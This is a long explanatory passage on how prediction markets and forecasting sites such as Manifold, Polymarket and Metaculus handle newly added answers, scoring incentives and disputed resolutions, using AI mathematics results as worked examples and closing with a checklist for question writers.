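Manifold's play money is mana (M). A Yes share in an answer pays M1 if the answer wins, and a No share pays M1 if the answer loses.

Manifold's published code for adding answers, *create-answer-cpmm.ts*, shows how the site protected earlier bets as of May 2024. Whoever creates a question decides whether nobody, only the creator or anyone can add answers. If the answers have to add up to 100%, the list also needs an "Other", because the new answer comes out of it. When someone adds Moonshot, the site adjusts the holdings in "Other":

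- A trader with Yes shares in "Other" receives the same number of Yes shares in Moonshot for free, and keeps the ones in "Other".
- A trader with No shares in "Other" gives them up and receives the same number of Yes shares in every earlier answer, here Anthropic and OpenAI.

When Moonshot is added to a market that listed only Anthropic, OpenAI and "Other", a trader with 100 Yes shares in "Other" ends up with 100 Yes shares in Moonshot and 100 in the narrower "Other". Only one of the two can win, so she still gets M100 if anyone except Anthropic or OpenAI comes first, and nothing otherwise. A trader with 100 No shares in "Other" would have received M100 if Anthropic or OpenAI won. His shares are replaced with 100 Yes shares in each of those companies, which pay M100 in the same two cases. If he had kept his No shares, they would also have paid out on a Moonshot win, which he had bet against.

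Shares in the answers "Anthropic" and "OpenAI" need no conversion, because those answers mean the same as before. Shares in "Other" bought after the addition do not cover the new answer.

Manifold also has questions where the probabilities of the answers do not have to add up to 100%. Each new answer is then a separate yes/no question, which normally starts at 50%, however unlikely the answer is.

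### Where the new price comes from

Manifold traders often buy from an automatic market maker, which holds a pool of Yes and No shares in each answer. It sets the price by dividing the No shares in the pool by the total, so 400 Yes and 100 No shares give a price of 20%. The person who adds an answer pays a fixed fee, which goes into the pools. Manifold returns whatever is left of such subsidies when a question resolves, but tells people to expect a loss.

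Suppose the fee is M100, and the pool for "Other" holds 400 Yes and 100 No shares. The site turns the fee into 100 Yes and 100 No shares. It also copies the 300 surplus Yes shares in the old pool, for the same reason it copies traders' shares. Moonshot and "Other" then each have a pool of 400 Yes and 100 No shares and a price of 20%. The four prices add up to 120%.

The site corrects this by betting against all four answers equally. If the other pools are about the same size, roughly 61 No shares in each answer are enough. They cost M178 and are certain to return M184, because three of the four answers must lose. The site puts the M6 difference back into the pools.

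| Answer | Before | Moonshot added | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 42.4% |
| OpenAI | 30% | 30% | 24.6% |
| Moonshot | not listed | 20% | 16.5% |
| Other | 20% | 20% | 16.5% |
| Total | 100% | 120% | 100% |

The combined probability of everyone except Anthropic and OpenAI has risen from 20% to 33%, though nobody has changed their mind. The jump is smaller in a market with more money. If the pool for "Other" held 4,000 Yes and 1,000 No shares, the same fee would start Moonshot at about 3%. Because the starting price depends on the fee and the size of the pool, it isn't useful as a forecast until people have traded.

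The correction can also trigger trades for people who are not paying attention. The site cancels standing offers on "Other" but not those on earlier answers, so someone who had offered to buy Anthropic at 45% may find that the offer has gone through, although nothing about Anthropic has changed. Part of the fee may also be wasted. In the post *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025), a user complains that the site discards surplus shares when it adds money to multiple-choice pools.

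### Polymarket reserves places in advance

Polymarket, where people bet with cryptocurrency, creates extra answers in advance and decides later what they mean. According to 0xkowloon's *Neg Risk*, a guide to the site's contracts, a question with many answers is a group of up to 256 yes/no questions, and the software allows only one of them to resolve "Yes". Polymarket's *Negative Risk Markets* explains that these questions are linked, so a trader can exchange one No share in any answer for one Yes share in every other answer.

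Traders who make this exchange could lose money if Polymarket simply added outcomes to the list. Suppose a trader exchanges 100 No shares in Anthropic for 100 Yes shares in OpenAI and 100 in "Other". Polymarket then creates a new question for Moonshot, and Moonshot wins. The shares in OpenAI and "Other" pay nothing, but the No shares the trader gave up would have paid $100.

When new outcomes may appear after an event opens, Polymarket lists named outcomes, placeholders with labels such as "Person A", and an explicit "Other". When a new contender appears, the company posts a public notice assigning it to one of the placeholders, and "Other" stops covering it. Anyone who exchanged No shares earlier already holds Yes shares in that placeholder. As of December 2026, Polymarket applies these rules to both its older contracts and its newer Protocol V2.

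This system protects the exchange but leaves bets on "Other" at risk. The table shows what 100 shares in "Other" pay if a trader bought them before the platform added Moonshot as a separate outcome.

| Who comes first | 100 Yes shares, Manifold | 100 Yes shares, Polymarket | 100 No shares, Manifold | 100 No shares, Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic or OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Moonshot | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
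| Anyone else | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

If Polymarket never named Moonshot, its columns would match Manifold's, because an unnamed winner resolves to "Other". A Moonshot win can therefore pay either side, depending on whether Polymarket posted a notice.

A buyer of "Other" is betting both that the winner will be a surprise and that Polymarket will not name it before the question closes. If a surprise has a 20% chance and Polymarket names nine out of ten surprises before then, a Yes share in "Other" is worth 2 cents. This is why Polymarket warns people in its documentation to trade only named outcomes and not "Other" directly. The price of "Other" on Polymarket is therefore a poor estimate of the chance of a surprise.

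A trader can still make a bet on a surprise that no notice can alter, by buying No shares in every named outcome. With Anthropic at 50 cents and OpenAI at 30 cents, 100 No shares in each cost $50 + $70 = $120. They return $100 if either company wins and $200 if anyone else does. The trader loses $20 or gains $80, the same as with 100 shares in "Other" at 20 cents under Manifold's rule, but the bet ties up six times as much money.

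### How Metaculus scores a list of options

Metaculus forecasters report probabilities, so there are no shares to convert. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities must add up to 100%. When Metaculus introduced the format, it included an "Auto-sum" button that spreads any missing probability proportionally over the options. If the list has no "Other" option, the resulting forecast no longer shows any probability the forecaster had left for an unlisted outcome.

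Metaculus uses two versions of the log score, and the first, the Baseline score, compares the forecast with equal shares. If P is the probability given to the winner and N the number of options, the score is

100 × (ln P − ln(1/N)) / ln N = 100 × (1 + ln P / ln N).

A perfect forecast scores 100, and equal shares score 0. The same probability therefore scores more on a longer list.

| Number of options | Equal share | Score for 20% on the winner | Score for 50% on the winner |
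|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3% | −46 | +37 |
| 4 | 25% | −16 | +50 |
| 8 | 12.5% | +23 | +67 |

The worst possible score on a list of eight is −232, which corresponds to giving the winner 0.1%, so nobody can score minus infinity.

The adjustment is fair only if all the options are plausible. A forecaster who gives four companies 25% each scores 0 on a list of those four, whichever wins. If the question writer adds four companies with no chance, the same forecast scores +33. One of the site's leaderboards adds up Baseline scores, so a padded list helps everyone who forecasts on the question.

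### Forecasts that are older than the option

Metaculus lets its administrators decide whether to change an open question, and says they mainly consider fairness to people who have already forecast. A clarification is most appropriate soon after a question opens, when forecasters can still revise with little effect on their scores. Adding an option after a question has been open for a year is harder to justify on those grounds. When the wording turns out not to fit, administrators often annul the question instead.

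If the list grows, the Baseline formula needs a further rule, because it assumes that the number of outcomes, N, is fixed. Metaculus's time-averaged scores treat each day as a separate question, whose weight nobody may change afterwards. By the same logic, each day's forecast should be scored on the list as it stood that day. If Moonshot wins, forecasts made before it was added are scored on their probability for "Other", and later ones on their probability for Moonshot.

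Suppose a question with three options runs for 100 days, and an administrator adds Moonshot as a fourth option after day 60. A forecaster gives "Other" 20% until then and Moonshot 15% afterwards, and Moonshot wins. The forecast scores −46 for the first 60 days and −37 for the last 40, an average of −43. If the platform recalculated the first 60 days as if there had always been four options, the score for those days would be −16 and the average would be −24.

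The recalculation gives forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. A difference of 1 in the log score is worth 91 points on a list of three outcomes and 72 on a list of four. If forecasters expect every surprise to lengthen the list, they know that their early forecasts will get the lower weight whenever "Other" turns out to be right. Someone who believes 50%, 30% and 20%, with the 20% on "Other", would then get the best expected score by reporting 52.2%, 31.3% and 16.5%, which are proportional to each belief multiplied by its weight. Scoring each day on its own list avoids this, because forecasters know the weight when they forecast.

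The Peer score, Metaculus' other version, does not depend on N. It is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's. But it can reward people who fail to update when an outcome is added. Suppose two forecasters each have 20% on "Other" when Moonshot is added. One splits hers into 5% for Moonshot and 15% for the rest, and the other leaves his unchanged. If Moonshot wins and the platform credits him with his old 20%, he beats her by 139 points.

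A platform can prevent this by withdrawing all old forecasts when it adds an option. Metaculus already lets forecasters withdraw. They keep their scores for the time their forecast stood and score nothing until they forecast again. Automatic withdrawal would hurt people who don't notice the change, so the platform would have to notify them.

Question groups avoid this problem. Metaculus asks a separate yes/no question about each company and scores each one on its own, and the probabilities do not have to add up to 100%, so adding a question about Moonshot does not change the existing ones. But the new question also doesn't prompt people to lower their probabilities for Anthropic and OpenAI, and someone who expected a surprise from the start gets no direct credit unless the group includes a question about one.

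### Gaining from the timing

On Manifold, the best time to add an answer is after news has made "Other" expensive. Suppose traders learn that Moonshot has almost certainly won and push "Other" up to 95%, and someone then adds Moonshot. When the price of "Other" is above 50%, the code gives the new answer and "Other" a price of 50% each before the correction. Earlier traders keep their payouts, but the next trader can buy Moonshot at about half of what everybody thinks it is worth. The profit comes out of the pools, so the people who subsidised the question pay for it. The person who adds the answer is well placed to buy first, and if only the creator can add answers, only the creator has this advantage.

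Adding an answer early to raise the value of a holding is less attractive. In the example with the M100 fee, a trader's 100 shares in "Other" become 100 shares in each of two answers, and their total price rises from M20 to M33. She would have to pay M100 to gain M13, and selling the shares would push their prices down. In a market big enough for her to sell without moving the price, the increase is much smaller.

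Polymarket gives traders a larger stake in when an outcome is added. Traders with No shares in "Other" want Polymarket to name Moonshot as soon as possible, and those with Yes shares hope it never does. Polymarket makes the decision, so a trader who can predict or influence it can profit without knowing anything about AI models. Polymarket does not allow its clarifications to change the fundamental intent of a question, but that rule does not prevent such profits, because the question is still who will come first and only the meaning of "Other" has changed.

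On Metaculus, a forecaster who expects Moonshot to be the outcome can immediately raise her probability for "Other" and start earning a better score. She has little reason to ask for Moonshot to be listed, and one good reason not to ask.

### Credit for thinking of it

A forecaster who thinks of an unlisted outcome can lose points by telling others about it, because Peer scores on a question always add up to zero. Suppose she thinks of Moonshot and gives "Other" 30%, while everyone else gives it 10%. If Moonshot wins while it is unlisted, her Peer score is +110. If she explains her reasoning in a comment and everyone else moves to 30%, her score is 0. The loss is greater in tournaments, because each forecaster's share of the prize money is proportional to the square of their total Peer score. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) argues more generally that forecasting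 competitions sometimes give people reasons not to reveal their best forecasts.

Metaculus has two medals that can reward someone for pointing out a missing outcome, whether or not that outcome happens. According to Metaculus, the medal for comments uses an h-index, so a person with an index of 10 has written at least 10 comments with at least 10 upvotes each. A single comment can raise the index by only one, however many upvotes it gets. The other medal goes to people who write questions that attract many forecasters, so turning an overlooked outcome into its own question could help someone earn it.

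Manifold rewards the idea more directly. Suppose a trader in the larger market thinks Moonshot, which starts at about 3%, has a 15% chance. Leaving aside the links with other answers, she can buy about 1,900 shares for M134 before the price reaches 15%, and she expects them to return M286. After the M100 fee, her expected profit is about M52. If she agrees with everyone else that the chance of any unlisted answer winning was 20%, she would have expected no profit from buying "Other" at that price. She can profit from knowing which unlisted answer is likely only if Moonshot is added. But a trader who only thinks "Other" is underpriced can buy it without naming an answer.

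These rewards all depend on somebody having already asked the right question. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten proposed a separate contest for 2025, for 250-word essays about a very big development that none of the contest's ordinary questions covered. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, would choose the winner. This would reward a kind of foresight that no scoring rule measures, but it would rely on one person's judgement of what mattered.

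A platform could charge a fee for adding a missing answer and award a prize if that answer wins. With a fee of 100 points and a prize of 2,000, adding an answer is worthwhile on average only if its chance of winning is above 5%, which would discourage idle guesses. The prize would not depend on the reported probability, so it would not weaken the incentive to forecast honestly. The platform would still have to stop people from claiming the prize with near-duplicates, such as "Moonshot" and "a Chinese company".

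## Deciding which outcome happened, and what to do when the rules did not foresee it

After an event, someone has to decide which answer it matches, and every score and payout depends on that decision. The decision is usually quick, but it becomes hard when the event meets only some of a question's conditions. In 2026 AI produced several such events in mathematics, where people seldom argue about the facts.

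### A proof without a journal

Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* is a market on a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. It has four answers. "Pure Human Effort" wins if mathematicians prove the conjecture "without significant AI assistance". "AI Model" wins if an AI generates the proof "(mostly) independently" and people then verify it. "Human-AI Collaboration" wins if both make substantial contributions. The proof also has to pass peer review, appear in a prestigious journal and convince leading experts. If nobody produces one by 2028, "No proof" applies and Manifold annuls the market.

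On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. They had also written it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that the proof is correct.

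| Condition in the rules | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Someone has verified the proof | Met, by computer |
| Leading experts recognise it as valid | Partly met |
| It has passed peer review | Not met |
| It has appeared in a prestigious journal | Not met |
| People produced it without significant AI help | Ruled out |
| An AI produced it mostly independently | Arguable |
| People and AI both contributed substantially | Arguable, and the better fit |

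Some experts accepted the result within two days, after double-checking the Lean certificate (Häggström, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, 2026). But Alpöge posted the proof as code on his own website and did not write a conventional research paper (TechSpot, *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI*, 2026).

Alpöge's own account supports two answers about who deserves credit. He planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the right analogue of that setting. But he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and the step he found most startling was Claude's. The word "mostly" allows a resolver to choose "AI Model" by giving more weight to the end of the work, or "Human-AI Collaboration" by giving more weight to the beginning.

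Waiting for a journal to publish a proof could change which outcome wins. Claude's explanation of the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages, so the version a journal eventually prints may contain years of human work, which would favour "Collaboration". Another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, is working on a separate 940-page attempt, which he says is far from ready. If he fixed it without AI help and a journal printed it first, a strict reader of the rules could award the market to "Pure Human Effort". If no journal prints any proof in time, the market is annulled under the rules, even though the theorem is proved. The deadline is also unclear, because it is given as "by 2028" but the listed closing date is 2029.

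"No proof" had a separate defect. Its buyers could never make a profit, because they would get their stake back if no proof came and lose it if one did. It was nevertheless priced at 75% when 16 people had taken part and 86% when 20 had, apparently because traders read it as a bet on whether a proof would come. When it was at 75%, the other answers stood at 1.7%, 3% and 20%, which become 7%, 12% and 81% when scaled up to total 100%. Anyone who had read the rules closely could have bought "Human-AI Collaboration" at a quarter of its value, with a refund if nothing happened. But people had traded only M282 in total, so there was little to gain by correcting the price.

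A better-drafted question was much easier to settle. In Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?*, the date of public release determines which proof is first, and the answer is "no" if someone else releases a valid proof before OpenAI does. Alpöge's timeline of the advances behind his proof begins with an OpenAI announcement on 6 October, but under this rule the origin of the ideas doesn't matter. The rules also allow the deadline to be extended if a proof's validity is still uncertain. However, the opening sentence requires a valid proof, while a later passage counts any OpenAI document that "claims to prove" the hypothesis, provided nobody has released a valid proof earlier. A flawed paper from OpenAI in October would have met only the second standard.

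### What the Clay Institute wants

Some questions leave the decision to the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium Prizes. Under its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute considers a solution only if a qualifying outlet published it at least two years ago and mathematicians around the world generally accept it.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls Alpöge's announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance", but describes the road from there to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" as arduous. The institute wrote its rules when computer verification was far less developed, but holds that their principles, which concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding, remain valid. This implies that a Lean certificate cannot earn the prize alone, because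 it establishes only correctness.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and define a proof as something that people can share and understand and that gives them insight. This dispute is about the word "proof" and does not affect the truth of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean check establishes. A question writer who cares only about truth can avoid the dispute by accepting "a proof that Lean's checker accepts, with no added assumptions".

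The two-year rule makes a large difference to dates. Even if a journal had printed the Riemann proof the day after Clay's statement, no award could follow before December 2028. Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* lists a market from Kalshi, a US exchange for bets on events, that pays only when Clay officially announces an award. For an award before 2028, a paper would have had to appear before 2026. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the autumn of 2026 perfectly and still lost that bet. (Hardly anyone did. Days before the announcement, the central Metaculus estimate for the Riemann hypothesis was 2035.)

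Polymarket's wording for 2025, which Struct's *Will a Millennium Prize Problem be solved before the end of 2025* reproduces, was looser. Either an award or an official announcement that one of the problems "has been solved" was enough. The same wording for 2026 could lead to a dispute over Clay's December statement, in which Clay celebrated the announcement of a verified proof but did not declare the problem solved.

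Another problem is that Kalshi's rules demand "a positive proof as originally stated, not a counterexample or disproof". The Navier–Stokes problem is about equations that describe how fluids flow. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* (2026), it can be solved either by proving that the solutions always stay smooth or by finding a case where they "blow up". In September 2026 OpenAI found a blow-up. One trader could call this a counterexample to smoothness, and another a positive proof of one of the two answers the problem allows. If Clay pays the prize for it, the market's title points to "yes", but a literal reading of its rules may point to "no".

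### Who solved it?

According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians found the blow-up, and a Lean check confirmed it. OpenAI announced the result on 8 September.

*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) summarises the dispute over credit that followed the announcement. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on the problem with Alpöge for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and they had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI says it heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems, set its agents to work, and had its solution on 5 September, about 88 hours after launching the first agents. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the Codex sessions that contained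 his drafts, and wrote that he got no answer. OpenAI offered to wait for him to publish, or to let him write a paper about OpenAI's result, but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because he works for a competitor.

The resulting paper names OpenAI as its author but acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced it together, according to the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026). People can therefore know the whole timetable and still disagree about who solved the problem, and question writers have drawn the line in very different places:

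- In Manifold's *Will Artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2050?*, people may prompt the model but may add no new mathematical insight. Alpöge's plan for the Riemann proof would probably break this rule. For OpenAI's agents, the answer depends on what was in the prompts.
- Manifold's *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* requires that the AI receive credit as the principal solver, so the wording of an acknowledgement could decide it. It also requires a journal, but not Clay's approval.
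- Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* dates success from the day someone posts a valid proof, but stays open long afterwards so that disputes can surface. This separates the date of the event from the date of the decision, which is usually what a forecaster wants.

A simpler question can be less sensitive to disputes over credit. The Metaculus user isinlor (2020) posted *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, and 230 forecasters later put the probability at 38%. The next problem solved was Navier–Stokes, and both rival groups relied heavily on AI. The answer therefore depends less on which group gets credit than on whether heavy reliance on AI counts as "solved by AI".

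### A gold medal that did not count

In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. That was just enough for gold, as Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) describes. Polymarket had a market on whether an AI would win gold that year, with $1 million in bets. In the last trades that Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* lists, "no" cost 99.9 cents.

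The explanation is in the rules, which name two sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad prize. The answer is "yes" if either shows that an AI has won its challenge, but each challenge has its own conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky had complained years earlier that the Grand Challenge required developers to publish the AI openly before the contest began, which he called a "foolish little real-world obstacle". Companies testing unreleased models could not meet that requirement.

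Polymarket reused the text for 2026. "Yes" traded at 82 cents when volume was about $6,000, according to Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*. By the time volume reached $10,014, the price had fallen to 15 cents, according to Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*. The rules had not changed. Traders probably priced the market by its title at first and by its resolution sources later.

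Yudkowsky also had a bet with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on whether an AI would win gold at the International Math Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* resolves to "yes" if either man acknowledges that an AI has succeeded. Early in 2025 its traders argued over whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems. One held that this would satisfy the bet "at least in spirit", while another pointed to the words "an AI built before the IMO". One feared an unclear verdict, in which Yudkowsky or Christiano would admit that he had lost by the letter of the bet but claim to have been right in spirit. Christiano then wrote that he would judge only by the 2025 contest. Nobody lost a settled win, because he ruled months before anyone knew the result.

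A few lines of rules can prevent such arguments. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* requires the 2025 problems, the same time limits as for students, and a report within a month, and it allows problems and proofs in either ordinary or formal language.

### Four tests and one system

Bundling several conditions into one question creates a different weakness. In 2020 Metaculus opened a question about when someone would first announce a "weakly general" AI. A single system has to do four things:

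- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots that imitate people
- score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd schema challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
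- explore all 24 rooms of the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

Language models reached the required SAT maths score early. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700, above the 600 that marked the 75th percentile in 2016. But a model trained on much of the public web has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, and outsiders can't count them. The Loebner contest lapsed after 2019, so a resolver has to judge whether another test is of the same kind.

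The Atari game is the condition least likely to be met by accident. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours is 21.6 million frames, about a ninth of the 200 million that researchers usually allow a game-playing program. A company that sells chatbots gains little from running this test, and a specialised program that passed it would fail the other three. The question can therefore stay open long after most people would say that weakly general AI has arrived, so a forecast depends partly on whether anyone will run the tests. Suppose a capable system exists, and each of the four tests has an 80% chance of being run and reported within a year. If those chances are independent, the question has only a 41% chance of resolving within the year.

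### Who decides

On Manifold, the person who wrote the question usually resolves it, and clarifications appear in the question's text with a date. In Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal*, for example, the creator explained in a comment that outside safety testing of OpenAI's o3-mini counted as public access and that Google's internal tests of AlphaProof did not. In February 2025 the site added an AI-written summary of the comment to the rules. The creator also planned to copy the result of the market on Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet, which avoids a separate argument but would repeat any mistake in that market's resolution.

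Metaculus administrators decide which outcome happened, and they can close a question without an answer in two ways. They call it ambiguous if the facts remain unclear, for instance because reports conflict, and annul it if the facts are clear but the question's wording does not fit them. Nobody gets a score in either case.

Polymarket relies on an "oracle", a procedure for feeding facts into contracts that run on a blockchain. Someone proposes an answer and stakes a deposit on it. If nobody objects within a set period, the answer stands. An objector must also stake a deposit, and a repeated objection sends the question to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. Voters who side with the majority earn a reward, and the others lose a little of their stake.

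This procedure takes little effort when the answer is obvious, because anyone who proposes a false answer loses a deposit. When the wording is unclear, voters do best by guessing how others will vote, and the most popular reading of the rules may not be the most careful one. Voters can also hold bets on the question they are deciding. In late 2025, a market about Polymarket itself went to such a vote. Traders had staked over $59 million on whether its US platform would go live in 2025. According to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025), the company had let in a few testers, and traders disagreed about whether that was a launch.

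Kalshi decides outcomes itself, and it reached a different result from Polymarket when both had markets on who would "perform" at the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show. The singer Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics in the background without a microphone. *It's Not on the House*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, describes how Polymarket paid "yes" and Kalshi did not. Kalshi's rulebook excluded dancing without singing, but the company was unsure whether she had sung, so it used its discretion to settle at the last traded price, 26 cents for "yes" and 74 cents for "no". One trader who had backed "yes" complained to the US regulator and asked for about $3,700. The regulator replied that the platforms write their own rules.

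### How annulment distorts a forecast

The treatment of unclear cases affects forecasts long before any dispute. Suppose a question asks whether a model will score above 90% on a certain benchmark by 2028, and a forecaster believes the chance is 30%. She also expects that in half of those cases someone will show that the test questions had leaked into the training data, and that the platform will then annul the question. There are three possibilities:

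- a model passes and the result stands (15%)
- a model passes and the platform annuls the question (15%)
- no model passes (70%)

Annulled questions score nothing, so under the log score her expected score for reporting q is

0.15 ln q + 0.70 ln(1 − q).

The slope is zero when 0.15/q = 0.70/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.15/0.85, or 17.6%, so she does best by reporting 17.6% for something she thinks has a 30% chance. The calculation is the same as for outcomes missing from a list, except that annulment here removes part of the probability of one listed answer and none of the other's.

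In general, let p be the probability of "yes", a the chance of annulment if the truth is "yes", and b the chance if it is "no". The best report is

q = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)].

Annulment multiplies the forecast odds, p/(1 − p), by (1 − a)/(1 − b), where a and b are the probabilities of annulment if the event does and does not happen. This distorts the forecast only if annulment is more likely under one answer than the other. If it is equally likely under both, the factor is 1, however often the platform annuls.

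| Believed probability of "yes" | Best report if half of "yes" cases end in annulment | Best report if nine in ten do |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 17.6% | 4.1% |
| 60% | 42.9% | 13.0% |
| 90% | 81.8% | 47.4% |

Writers base the wording of AI questions on the world they know, so the more the world changes, the more likely the wording is to stop fitting. Platforms will therefore probably annul these questions mostly when developments are most dramatic. If they do, their forecasts will understate the chance of such developments, even if every forecaster is honest and well informed.

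Readers can bound the error if they also have a forecast of annulment. In the example, a companion question, "Will the platform annul this?", would be at 15%. Multiplying the 17.6% by the remaining 85% gives a 15% chance that the question resolves "yes" without being annulled. The annulled cases could all be "yes" or all be "no", so the true probability is between 15% and 30%. Platforms could help by publishing how often they annul questions on each topic, and what they think the answers would have been.

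### Partial payouts

A platform can also split the payout. Suppose traders put the chance of a clear "yes" at 10%, an unclear case at 20% and a clear "no" at 70%. The fair price of "yes" then depends on the rule for unclear cases.

| What happens in an unclear case | Fair price of "yes" |
|---|---|
| It counts as "no" | 10% |
| The platform returns all stakes | 12.5% |
| The platform pays the last traded price | 12.5% |
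| The platform pays half to each side | 20% |
| It counts as "yes" | 30% |

The prices differ by a factor of three even though traders agree about what is likely to happen. With a 50-50 rule, the fair price is 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20. That is also the best forecast to report on a platform that averages the "yes" and "no" scores in unclear cases. A 50-50 rule raises prices and forecasts for unlikely events, so a reader could mistake the 20% for the probability traders give the event, which is 10%.

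With payment at the last price, the fair price x satisfies x = 0.10 + 0.20x, the same as under a refund, but individual traders' results differ. A holder of 20 "no" contracts on Cardi B got $14.80, whatever they had cost. Someone who had paid 90 cents each lost $3.20, but would have broken even with a refund. Under last-price payment, a trader can also profit by pushing the price just before trading stops. Kalshi froze trading, but a trader who expects a freeze can act before it.

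### The letter and the spirit

When a question's rules conflict with its purpose, the resolver has to choose which to follow. One argument for following the rules is that forecasters can read them in advance, whereas if the resolver follows the purpose, forecasters also have to predict the resolver's judgment. Forecasters who studied the sources in the Polymarket rules for the IMO deserved to win, because the title did not specify what the contract paid for. Following the rules strictly also leaves the resolver less room to favour a friend or a large customer, and gives the losing side less to complain about.

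The argument for following the spirit of a question over its literal wording is that people usually consult a forecast to learn about the world. Someone who looks up the 2025 market and finds a price of 99.9 cents for "no" could conclude that no AI reached a gold-medal score that year, which is false. The same error affects anyone who uses old questions to train or grade forecasters. A literal reading can also produce an equally misleading "yes". The creator of Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis* confirmed that the answer would be "yes" if a person proved the hypothesis and an AI then recited the published proof from memory.

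Strict reading also tends to favour "no", because a single unmet condition is usually enough to rule out "yes". A trader in 2025 who gave 60% to an AI reaching a gold score, and 5% to a named source then recognising it, should have paid 3 cents on the dollar for "yes". That price would suit the contract but be a poor forecast of AI progress, since the trader thought a gold score was likely.

The letter of the rules should decide payouts and scores wherever it gives a definite answer, because people staked money or reputation on it. The spirit of the rules is most useful where the letter leaves a gap. The resolver can then ask how forecasters on both sides would have classified the case the day before it happened. If they would have agreed, as almost everyone would have that a proof of blow-up solves the Navier–Stokes problem, the resolver should follow them. If they would have split, no reading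 is fair to everyone, and a partial payout or annulment is the least bad choice. Either way, the resolver can publish a second verdict for the record, such as "Resolved no under the named sources; AI systems did reach the gold-medal score." This takes almost no effort and prevents most of the harm that a literal resolution does to later readers.

### A checklist for question writers

1. Write one sentence on what the question is meant to find out. Whoever has to fill a gap later will need it.

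2. Separate the event from the evidence, and give each its own deadline. For example: "Someone posts the proof before 2028, and Lean's checker or a journal confirms it before 2030."

3. Check that every answer can win. An answer that only triggers a refund, like "No proof", should not be on the list.

4. Define credit by something observable, such as who is named as an author or whether a person supplied any step of the argument. If two answers could both fit, state which takes priority.

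5. Read the named source's own rules. Find out whether it is still active, whether it will rule on this event at all, and how long it takes.

6. Give each condition its own question if you need to know about each one. If you combine them, make sure that somebody has a reason to run every test.

7. Decide beforehand whether an unclear case counts as "no", ends in a refund or splits the payout, and print the rule beside the forecast. Avoid refunds that would follow mostly from one answer.

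8. Name the person or body that decides, say how to appeal, and exclude anyone with a stake. Steptoe also advises platforms to limit their own discretion, since using it in a prominent market invites scrutiny.

9. Invent several awkward near misses and publish a ruling on each before the question opens. For a question about AI and mathematics, these could include a proof that a person steered, one that no human has understood, a disproof, and a correct result from a model that nobody outside the company can use.

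10. Date every later clarification, and make it as early as possible. Once people know what happened, any clarification moves money or points from one side to the other.

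## Scoring forecasts whose outcome cannot be checked

A question about AI can be well worded and still be impossible to score. For example, if AI wiped out humanity before 2100, no one would be left to score forecasts of that event, and if it didn't, forecasters would have to wait until 2100 for a result. Questions about what would have happened under a different policy can never be checked.

Ordinary scoring also gives forecasters an incentive to understate the risk of extinction. Suppose a platform promises to apply the log score in 2100 to forecasts of human extinction by that year. A forecaster who believes extinction has probability p, and reports q, is scored only if humanity survives, so her expected score is (1 − p) ln(1 − q). That is highest at q = 0 whatever p is, just as if the platform annulled every "yes". Researchers have therefore tried scoring forecasts against other forecasts,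 which are available immediately.

### Predicting the other group's median

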